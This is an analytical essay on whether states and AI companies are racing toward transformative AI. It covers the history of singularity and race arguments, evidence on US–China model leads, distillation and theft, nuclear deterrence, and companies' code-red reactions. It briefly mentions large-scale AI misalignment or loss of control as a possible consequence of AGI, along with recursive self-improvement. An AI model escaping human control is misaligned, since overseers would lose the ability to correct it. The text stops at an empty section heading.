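# Is a race to transformative AI already underway among states and companies?

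## What the claim says and what would make it true

The contest among states and companies to build the most capable artificial intelligence is usually called the "AI race." Most people who use the phrase mean the United States and China, or the few companies that train the most advanced models. In 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race," which made dominance in that race its primary goal. Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), dispute the description in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, arguing that the contest has no finish line and that a lead in it brings small and temporary rewards.

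The claim is that states and companies are already racing towards transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This goes beyond AI companies competing for customers or governments wanting a strong AI industry, which are not in dispute. Manufacturing figures illustrate the scale of the industrial revolution. In 1790, Europe accounted for about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output and China for about a third. By 1900, according to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021), Europe's share was 62% and China's was 6%.

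The term "transformative AI" describes AI by its effects, whereas "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence" describe it by its abilities. AGI performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence is far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that the consequences of AGI could match or exceed those of the industrial revolution. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have shortened quickly since then, and many people now expect AGI within a decade. A few maintain that it is already here.

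### The idea of a singularity

The argument that AI could change the world very fast goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster.

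Good also wrote, in the opening sentence of his paper, that human survival depended on building such a machine early. This was a reason for humanity as a whole to hurry, but it gave no country or company a motive to build one before another did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought competition into the argument at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "singularity" for the point after which machine intelligence drives change too fast for humans to foresee or follow. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that nobody could prevent it, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", because each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic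 advantage. In his view, a law against such an advance restrains only those who obey it, and so merely ensures that somebody else gets there first.

Vinge applied the same reasoning to safety rules. He thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous design. In both arguments, he assumed without defending it that some capable party will always be willing to ignore the restrictions and that the others cannot stop it. Whether that is true depends on how easily states can observe one another's work, what they can do to a violator, and how much they fear the result. Vinge left some room for choice, comparing the singularity to an avalanche that people cannot stop but whose starting conditions they can influence.

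The basic idea has changed little. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Rendall and colleagues think an early stage of this process is arguably already visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI engineers. Arbel and Tokson are more doubtful. They expect diminishing returns, with hardware, industrial capacity and electricity as the final bottlenecks. This dispute bears more on the size of the prize than on whether a race exists, since people can race hard for a prize that turns out to be small.

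### Early work on competition

Writers on the singularity soon examined Vinge's point about competition. Some had called for regulation to slow the field, and others had replied that regulation would fail because of rivalry between jurisdictions, as efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, asked how far the nuclear comparison holds. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) then set out three differences between the two cases.

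One difference is how much a short lead might matter. The first five nuclear powers held their first tests in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the gaps of several years did not let the United States keep its monopoly. During an intelligence explosion, a rival only a few months behind might have technology many generations older. The leader could then hold what later writers call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Another difference is that developing AI could itself cause a catastrophe, before anyone uses it as a weapon. The accident would threaten everyone while the benefits of being first would go to the winner, so each state has a reason to accept more risk than all of them would choose together. Shulman and Armstrong added that the states most optimistic or most careless about the danger would be the most likely to take the lead. The last difference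 is in verification. A bomb programme needs rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, but they thought AI research could proceed with only skilled people and computers. A state that cheated on a treaty might also become too strong to punish.

They concluded that states had more to gain from an agreement on AI than from nuclear treaties, but would find it harder to reach. Their position is more careful than Vinge's. Competition makes restraint difficult, but the shared danger is also a motive for restraint, and no general principle settles which is stronger. They later modeled part of the problem formally with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

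In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), the economist James Miller describes a firm that tries to build AGI and either fails harmlessly, makes its investors enormously rich, or sets off an event that destroys the value of money, perhaps by exterminating humanity. If the firm has a 10% chance of riches and a 90% chance of harmless failure, a sensible investor may well prefer other shares. Now suppose the firm changes its research plan so that the chance of riches stays at 10% but every failure is a catastrophe. The new plan is far worse for the world but more attractive to the investor, because no investment pays off in the 90% of cases that end in catastrophe, and this firm's shares beat nearly everything else on the market in the other 10%.

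Investors who see the danger in such a plan may still pay for it. In Muehlhauser's interview *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, Miller said that self-interested investors consider how much their own money changes the likelihood that the company will destroy humanity, not how high that likelihood is. He argued that their money changes it very little, because if they refuse, another investor will step in or another company will do the work.

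Another economist, Robin Hanson, replied that the conclusion depends on the extreme assumptions that one firm builds the whole system in one go and succeeds too fast for anyone else to react. He expected instead an industry in which each firm makes a small part of the product and competes with several others to make that part. Miller accepted that the history of technology favours Hanson's picture, and that his own analysis is worthless to anyone who gives an intelligence explosion a low enough probability. In effect, they disagreed about whether AI would be a race or an ordinary market.

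### Competition, technology races and arms races

In an ordinary market, companies want customers. A company that releases a good product six months after its rival loses some sales but may win them back with a lower price. *AI and Arms Races*, by the think tank CEPA, describes the AI industry as such a market, with profit as the motive and revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success.

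A technology race is a narrower case in which the participants seek the same capability, gain by getting it earlier, and change their pace in response to one another. An arms race is a technology or weapons race between states driven by fear of each other's military power. Writers on AI safety often use "arms race" more loosely. The entry *AI Arms Race* on the forum LessWrong, for instance, covers any situation in which several parties try to be the first to develop machine intelligence. This usage leaves out the fear of attack, which scholars of international relations have mainly had in mind.

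The classic definition of an arms race comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958): a competitive peacetime build-up by two states or coalitions that results from "conflicting purposes or mutual fears". Huntington added that many build-ups are not races. The United States Navy expanded in the 1880s and 1890s apparently without regard to what any other power was doing, and a government may also buy weapons to help an industry or reduce unemployment. For Huntington, a race depends on states setting their goals relative to each other's forces. Britain did this when it sized its fleet of capital ships in proportion to other navies, but it decided how many cruisers it needed from the requirements of its empire. If every state set its goals in the second way, Huntington argued, arms races would be impossible.

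Other scholars look for unusual growth in spending. Scharre uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which requires two or more states to increase military spending at abnormal rates, above 10% a year where 4 to 5% is normal, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. In 2021 military spending on AI was far below that threshold, and Scharre concluded that there was no AI arms race. He still thought that nations might well be in a technology race to adopt AI across their industries, since AI is more like electricity than a missile. The absence of an arms race therefore doesn't rule out a technology race.

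The hardest part is showing that one side is reacting to the other. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, the strategist Colin Gray (1982) observed that the United States and the Soviet Union each named the other as its main adversary, watched the other's weapons programmes closely and tracked the military balance. He denied that this was enough to make the relationship an arms race, and suspected that the concept was "mainly metaphor". Soviet forces grew in step with five-year plans and Soviet ideas about war. They responded to the overall level of American defence spending, and in small tactical ways to particular weapons, but seldom to a major American programme as such. Yet Gray also wrote that there was no question that an arms race existed, and that the Americans had been jogging while the Soviets ran. The two statements are largely compatible, because a slow reaction that is visible only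 in the totals is still a reaction, even if no immediate response to each new weapon can be found.

### Three tests

Taken together, this literature suggests what would have to be true for a race to transformative AI to be under way:

- The participants aim at the same capability.
- Arriving earlier pays.
- Each participant's speed or caution responds to the others.

Competitors in a race need a shared aim more specific than "AI". Huntington argued that a country with only a navy cannot race a country with only an army, because "no one can match divisions against battleships". Similarly, a government that wants AI in its factories and a government that wants superintelligence may both spend heavily without racing each other.

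One test of whether a race exists is whether arriving earlier brings an advantage. Some object that AI development has no finish line, but arms races have never had one either, so its absence does not prove that no race exists. The more serious part of the argument is that knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before it answers, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. This is good evidence for Arbel and Tokson's claim that leads in AI are short and that developers who speed up also speed up their rivals, which weakens the case for a race. But the episode also supports that case by suggesting that developers respond to one another, because in Arbel and Tokson's account competitors redirected their work once o1 had shown that the approach succeeded.

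The value of coming first also depends on politics. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, points out that the Second World War would have ended differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb first. It is much less clear that coming second mattered so much during the Cold War.

The test of response is the easiest one to get wrong, because fast growth on both sides looks like a race. Two firms might rent out computing power, one only in Europe and one only in Japan. If each starts with 100 units of capacity and expands to meet demand that grows by 40% a year, each will have about 274 units after three years. But if the Japanese firm had gone bankrupt in the first year, the European firm would still have reached 274 units, because it was responding to its own customers. The test is whether a participant would have acted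 differently if its rival had slowed down or sped up while everything else stayed the same. Nobody can observe this directly. The nearest substitutes are how participants reacted when a rival did something unexpected, and documents or testimony that explain a decision.

Haste can also be mistaken for evidence of a race. Four crashes during the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, killed 30 service members. Scharre recounts that pressure to keep to the schedule had led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. A company that shortens its safety tests may likewise be worried about its investors or its next round of financing rather than a competitor.

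However, a response can be part of an arms race even if it rests on wrong information. In 1909 the British government suspected that Germany was secretly building more battleships than it had announced, and ordered four extra ones of its own. The suspicion proved groundless, but Britain built the ships, and Huntington still lists the Anglo-German naval rivalry of 1898 to 1912 as an arms race.

Responding to a rival's moves is also not enough without the other two conditions. Two supermarkets may match each other's prices every week for years without either trying to reach anything before the other.

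### Racing without the end in view

None of the three tests requires the participants to be thinking about the singularity. Suppose two companies want to sell the best software for writing computer code, and each brings its next release forward whenever the other announces one. The capability they both aim at is the next model. Their managers think about revenue and have no opinion on superintelligence. If better coding software also speeds up AI research, the contest still moves both companies towards transformative AI. Two defence ministries that each want to detect missiles faster than the other could be in a similar position.

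Vinge expected something of this sort. Alongside AI, he described "intelligence amplification", meaning networks and interfaces that make people with computers more capable than people alone. He thought this work was proceeding naturally and that most of its developers did not recognise it as intelligence amplification. He thought the decisive event in AI itself might also surprise the researchers who caused it, and he imagined them explaining that they "were just tweaking some parameters".

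Huntington made awareness a condition of an arms race, but he meant that each state must know its own arms policy depends on the other's. A participant can easily know this without knowing where the competition leads. The founders of one company may expect superintelligence while the managers of its main competitor expect a better search engine, and the two companies can still push each other to move faster.

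Aware and unaware races require different evidence. If the participants have transformative AI in view, their plans and statements can reveal that aim, and they are racing towards it even if the technology never arrives. If they seek only profit or security, the claim that they are racing towards transformative AI depends on a technical forecast that the products they are hurrying to build lead there. A chief executive's speech about superintelligence is evidence of awareness, but it provides little evidence of whether the company would slow down if its rivals did.

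## What arriving first would be worth

The largest proposed reward for building superintelligence first is a decisive strategic advantage. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defined this as a level of technological and other advantages that would allow "complete world domination". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to states in *Situational Awareness* (2024), writing that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". On this view, coming second is worth almost nothing. If the view is wrong, being early may still bring advantages, but only the kind it brings in other industries.

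The argument for dominance, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the "dominance doctrine", runs in four steps:

1. One project gets ahead of the others.
2. Its AI becomes good enough to do AI research, and the research speeds up.
3. The gap widens, because the leader's research is now faster than anyone else's.
4. The leader turns its better AI into power that no rival can resist.

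### From a short lead to a long one

The lead has to exist when AI begins to speed up its own development, which may be long after anyone measured the lead. How large it must be depends on how fast AI improves from then on. Bostrom reasoned that if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, a project a few months ahead would probably finish before its nearest rival started. If the change took decades, several projects could go through it at the same time. He thought either outcome was possible for speeds in between.

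Research then has to keep accelerating. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that recursive self-improvement could bring important growth without becoming explosive. One condition for an explosion, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), is that AI improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of a company's research, but the next improvement of the same size requires three times as much work. That improvement will take one and a half times as long as the last, so progress slows even though AI is doing the research.

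Compute may also be a limit, because researchers need it to test their ideas. If a company had a million automated researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might have to wait to run experiments.

Nobody yet knows whether these conditions hold. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of work on self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations do not imply that progress will keep accelerating. AI researchers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

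Even rapid self-improvement would not widen the gap for long if rivals began the same process soon afterwards. Those who expect the leader to dominate reply that once AI alone sets the pace of research, the first to reach that point will pull away, even from a small lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more cautious in 2025, writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Much depends on how well the leader keeps its secrets. In the mathematical model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the gap between closed laboratories gradually widens when they exchange little, whereas exchange spreads the gains across all of them. The model's strategic settings are illustrative, so it does not estimate how fast real companies would diverge.

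### What a six-month lead means

The advantage from a lead in time depends on how fast the technology is improving. If capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months makes the leader 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower. This only works for measures of capability that can keep doubling, such as the length of the tasks an AI can complete, and not for test scores capped at 100%.

If capability doubles every twelve months, a developer with a six-month lead has AI that is 2^(6/12), or about 1.4 times, as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every three months, the leader's AI is 2^(6/3), or four times, as capable. When the follower's AI can manage a task that takes a person one day, the leader's can manage about a day and a half of work in the slower case and four days in the faster one. In both cases, the follower needs six months to reach the leader's current capability.

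The fourfold gap is larger but stable, because both sides are moving at the same speed. Bostrom's argument depends on a growing gap. Suppose both sides' capabilities are doubling every twelve months when the leader, six months ahead, automates its research and starts doubling every three months. If the follower continues at its old pace, after a year the leader will be about 11 times as capable as the follower, which would need another three and a half years to reach the level the leader has at that point. But if the follower also automates its research when it reaches the same level, six months after the leader did, the gap stops growing at fourfold and the lead stays at six months.

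### How large the leads are

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark results into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to estimate how many months one group of models trails another. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used the index to compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The comparison is also relevant to China, because the best open-weight models of 2026 have been Chinese.

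The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), runs the models itself and estimates their ability from which tasks they solve and how hard those tasks are. It tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May 2026 and a model from the Beijing company Z.ai two months later (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the gap in hacking skills, according to Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026).

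| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data from 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese models behind the American frontier | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind leading American models | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Best open-weight models behind best closed ones | 4 months on average since January |
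| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months (level with GPT-5.2) |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months (level with Claude Opus 4.6) |
| AISI, in Clark | July 2026 | Leading open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |

According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found that the gap between the United States and China "has effectively closed", that the lead had changed hands several times since early 2025, and that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the gap had been between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. By contrast, Epoch finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

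Stanford's figure differs from the others partly because it measures a gap in score, while they measure gaps in time. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152, only 4% below the 158 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Yet Google had released a model five months before Kimi K2.6 that scored 153. A small gap in score can therefore correspond to a lead of several months.

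The measured gap also depends on the test. On a public set of software problems, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private set that CAISI had built, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The private tasks may be harder, but companies can also tune their models to public tests or accidentally train on the answers.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, shows a similar split. Moonshot announced it in July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks. According to the blogger scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. The British and American governments' AI institutes then had K3 attempt a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*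 (2026), K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On another test, the American models gained full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 cases, and K3 did so in none.

The American companies are closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals. In Epoch's spring data, GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. The margin of error is wider than these differences (Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 is 155 to 166), so their order is uncertain.

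Most of these comparisons rest on models that companies have released. A company that uses a model for its own research for several months before releasing it has a longer lead than the release dates suggest, and internal use matters most for recursive self-improvement. With that caveat, the evidence supports a lead of roughly four to eight months for the United States over China and no clear lead for any single American company. How much a six-month lead matters depends on the speed of progress, as the example above shows.

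### How followers catch up

A follower can copy a leading model without seeing inside it, by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model to give similar answers. Engineers call this distillation, and it gives the follower some of the results of expensive research for the price of the queries. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense, because a copier learns only what the original shows in its answers, and the public versions of American models have safeguards that block much hacking work.

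A rival that steals a trained model gets all of it, because the model is a file. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage cites a finding by security experts at the research institute RAND that the leading AI companies are years away from reliably stopping a sophisticated state attacker. He also lists known cases, including a reported hack of OpenAI in 2023 and the reported theft of trade secrets from Google by a Chinese national. The American think tank CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI in case China builds it first.

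Researchers who change employers also carry knowledge of which methods worked and which failed, even if they take no documents. Some of this knowledge can cross borders, since China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers while the United States attracts the most talented, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*.

Companies don't need to steal a model that has been released openly. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it from a public website and running it on its own machines, and any company that has fallen behind can do the same. Every developer therefore has access to AI a few months behind the frontier, although a developer that has a model may not know how to build the next one.

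Chips are much harder to copy. According to Segal, in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters and China had 15%. With those shares, if China stole an American model that could do AI research, it could run only about a fifth as many copies as the United States. Anthropic, which wants stricter controls on chip exports, wrote in May 2026 that democracies had a substantial lead in compute but that Chinese laboratories were "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. Brundage also expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by computing power.

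A leader could also try to widen its lead by keeping its best models to itself. That would stop distillation and open release, but not theft or staff moving to rivals. A lasting lead is therefore more plausible than recent gaps between released models suggest, provided the leader has far more compute and can keep its secrets.

### Turning a lead into power

Even a large lead in AI is not yet power over other countries. Jacob Stokes, in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), sets aside whether AGI will arrive and asks what the United States or China could do with it. He names five mechanisms through which it could change the balance between them:

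- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- consolidated influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects

AGI could weaken the country that develops it first. A state that loses control of its AI gains nothing, and Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society and preserve social cohesion. He concludes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". It would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and he thinks turning it into dominance could sometimes prove unworkable.

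The most detailed objection about military power comes from the political scientist James Fearon, in the same volume as Brundage. He argues that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so a weak state can deter a strong one. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon infers that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

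To escape this situation, the leader would have to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons in one surprise attack or intercept nearly all of them in flight. Fearon thinks both are unlikely, even with superintelligence. A surprise attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so he doubts that any AI could reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could make the problem harder by using decoys.

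A perfect missile shield has similar problems. An attacker can use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the other country in advance, as traffickers do with drugs. Most of these countermeasures don't require AGI.

Fearon's argument has limits. He concedes that he has no answer if superintelligence can control the minds of generals and leaders, and that AGI could help a state seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from a country that has them. Countermeasures also take time, so a state that learns over ten years that its submarines are becoming easier to find can respond, but one that learns this within a few months may not be able to. His case is therefore strongest if AI advances gradually and in view of others, and weakest if there is a sudden intelligence explosion, which the dominance argument relies on.

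In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that very advanced AI might dominate rivals that have only today's systems, but not rivals that are slightly behind. Dominance may therefore require a lead that is sudden and large enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, which they think may be hard to get.

Arriving first would not necessarily make the winner safe either. An article in Lawfare argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world, and if it threatens deterrence, it endangers international security whoever wins. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a first strike, even if unfounded, could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, warn that an all-out race driven by the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage" poses serious risks to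 U.S. security.

Roggeveen, at the Lowy Institute, also objects that AI development has no finish line. He draws on Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology and doubts that any advantage from superintelligence would be decisive. Wang expects that if American laboratories achieved it, Chinese ones would follow closely, and that unless the advantage were decisive immediately, the United States would lose its monopoly as it did with the atomic bomb. Wang prefers to speak of winning "the AI future", which also depends on electricity, manufacturing, and how well companies and workers use the technology.

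The two sides disagree about a factual question, whether one lead could become permanent. If it could, the contest would end when someone gained that decisive strategic advantage. Stokes adds that the arrival of AGI may be neither a single event nor something outsiders can observe. States might then disagree about whether anyone had won. Even if no lead can become permanent, those who are ahead benefit for as long as they stay ahead.

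### The commercial reward

A company can profit from being early without dominating anyone. A customer with a difficult programming job this month will pay for the best model available this month, and an equally good one that comes out four months later is no help. The income can then pay for the chips that train the next model. None of this requires recursive self-improvement, a widening lead over rivals or any military use.

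But the reward is smaller than a winner-takes-all prize, and followers share in it. Z.ai is about six months behind the American frontier by CAISI's measure, and it had only $105 million in revenue in 2025. Investors valued it at $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and at $65 billion by the middle of July.

Followers also limit what a leader can charge. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model it considered, DeepSeek was cheaper to run on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Once a cheaper model can do the same job, the leader can charge extra only for what only its newest model can do, so it has to keep producing new ones.

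This gives companies a reason to hurry even if Fearon and Wang are right about dominance. But many ordinary markets offer a similar reward for being early, so this reward alone cannot show that the companies are in a race to transformative AI.

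## The companies: whether they aim at the same thing and react to one another

The case for a race among AI companies depends on what they aim at and how they respond to one another. The most important American companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Their aims are public, but their reasons for hurrying are harder to establish. They sell to the same customers, buy similar chips and read the same research, so a change in any of these could speed them all up at once, even if none were reacting to the others.

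### What the companies want to build

OpenAI has published the most precise target. In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, it wrote that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour. The company's larger goal is AGI, which it defines as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

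Anthropic's chief executive prefers the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that such AI was likely if the trends of the past decade continued for another year or two. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, sets an earlier threshold, at which its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if automated research seemed to have doubled the pace of AI progress. OpenAI hopes to have AI with similar abilities by March 2028.

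Google DeepMind also aims to build AGI. Its researchers' paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes powerful AI as plausible by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in his letter *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence was "now in sight". He wanted to give it to individuals, and contrasted this with companies that would direct it centrally towards automating work. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated purpose of understanding the universe. That purpose is too vague to compare with the others' goals, but xAI trains the same kind of general-purpose model.

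These differences concern what the AI would be for. The companies are pursuing the same capability, so they meet the test of a shared aim. A sceptic could answer that talk of superintelligence attracts investors and staff. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. But OpenAI measures its progress towards automated research against targets with set dates, and both OpenAI and Anthropic list AI that improves AI among the dangers their safety policies cover, so the people in charge of at least these two companies know where the work may lead.

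### What they are spending

According to Segal, American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. He quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. The four largest American cloud providers planned about $325 billion of capital spending for 2025, and forecasts for 2026 exceeded $500 billion.

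Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue, so Anthropic must expect to grow a great deal.

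Growing customer demand alone could explain these sums. Rivalry would be the better explanation if Anthropic had ordered more capacity, or ordered it sooner, because a competitor was about to take it. The totals cannot show which explanation is right, but the minutes of the meetings that approved the contracts might.

### What a slow company loses

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) provides the best measurement of the penalty for falling behind. It uses weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch from one company's model to another's by changing a few characters of code. The median frontier model lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, three quarters within twenty and about 96% within a year.

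An old AI model works as well as it did at release. It loses share because buyers compare it with the alternatives, and newer models from other companies take about four fifths of what it loses. Zhang and colleagues estimate a demand model in which the rate of decline equals buyers' sensitivity to capability multiplied by the growth in rivals' capability, so the decline would stop if rivals stopped improving.

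The penalty is smaller than it first looks. The whole market grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than before. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually ready to switch, and large firms with negotiated contracts move more slowly. A frontier model's share halves in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but does not decline in translation.

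A company that misses a release also keeps most of what it has learned. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries into its next models loses roughly 40 to 50% of its value in a year, while a single model loses 96%. Arriving earlier is therefore an advantage, as it must be in a race, but a company that is late to one round can compete in the next.

### Code reds

A company's reaction to a rival is easiest to see after the rival makes a sudden move, because other possible causes, such as customer demand and chip prices, rarely change in the same week. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google declared a "code red", an internal emergency, soon afterwards. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) report in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* that Google merged its two AI divisions under Demis Hassabis in 2023, that Google co-founder Sergey Brin returned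 to full-time work, and that by December 2023 Google's Gemini model matched ChatGPT on a series of benchmarks.

Google's release of a public chatbot counts as a reaction to OpenAI's, because Google would probably have waited longer if OpenAI had waited another year. Cheaper compute does not explain the timing well, since Google had announced its own chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 and had not opened it to the general public. Customer demand is a better alternative explanation, but it was a rival's product, ChatGPT, that revealed how many people wanted to talk to a chatbot.

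It is less clear what Google was reacting to. If it mainly feared losing a market it had overlooked, it would have reason to slow down once its own product satisfied users. If it feared OpenAI's next model, it would slow down only when OpenAI did. Google's internal forecasts from that winter could show which fear mattered more, based on whether managers were estimating how many people would use a chatbot or how good OpenAI's next model would be.

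Three years later the positions had reversed. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and in early December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red planned to last eight weeks. Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million, while visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen for the second time that year. Altman, who has said "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen," postponed advertising, an expanded shopping service and, to a lesser extent, work on agents, so that staff could focus on ChatGPT and the models it runs on.

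OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that same month, but the release is weaker evidence of a reaction to Google than the postponed projects are. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the company had been working on the model for months and that the release date was not directly related to the code red, although the extra staff and attention had helped. OpenAI was counting on advertising for revenue, and rising demand for chatbots would normally be a reason to start selling advertisements sooner, so a threat from a competitor better explains the delay.

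The reaction did not clearly push OpenAI towards AGI. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes Altman as putting ChatGPT's quality first even though the company might have to pause its pursuit of AGI. A better chatbot needs a better model, so some of the effort probably served both goals. How OpenAI divided its computing power during those eight weeks would show whether it was mainly competing for customers, by serving users and polishing answers, or training more capable models, in which case Google's success had sped up the work that leads to transformative AI.

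Kahn and colleagues add that OpenAI had declared earlier code reds over DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude. Because these were responses to particular competitors, general growth in demand is unlikely to explain all of them. Some of the urgency may still be a management technique, as Facebook's "lockdowns" were when Google started a social network.

### Releases that come close together

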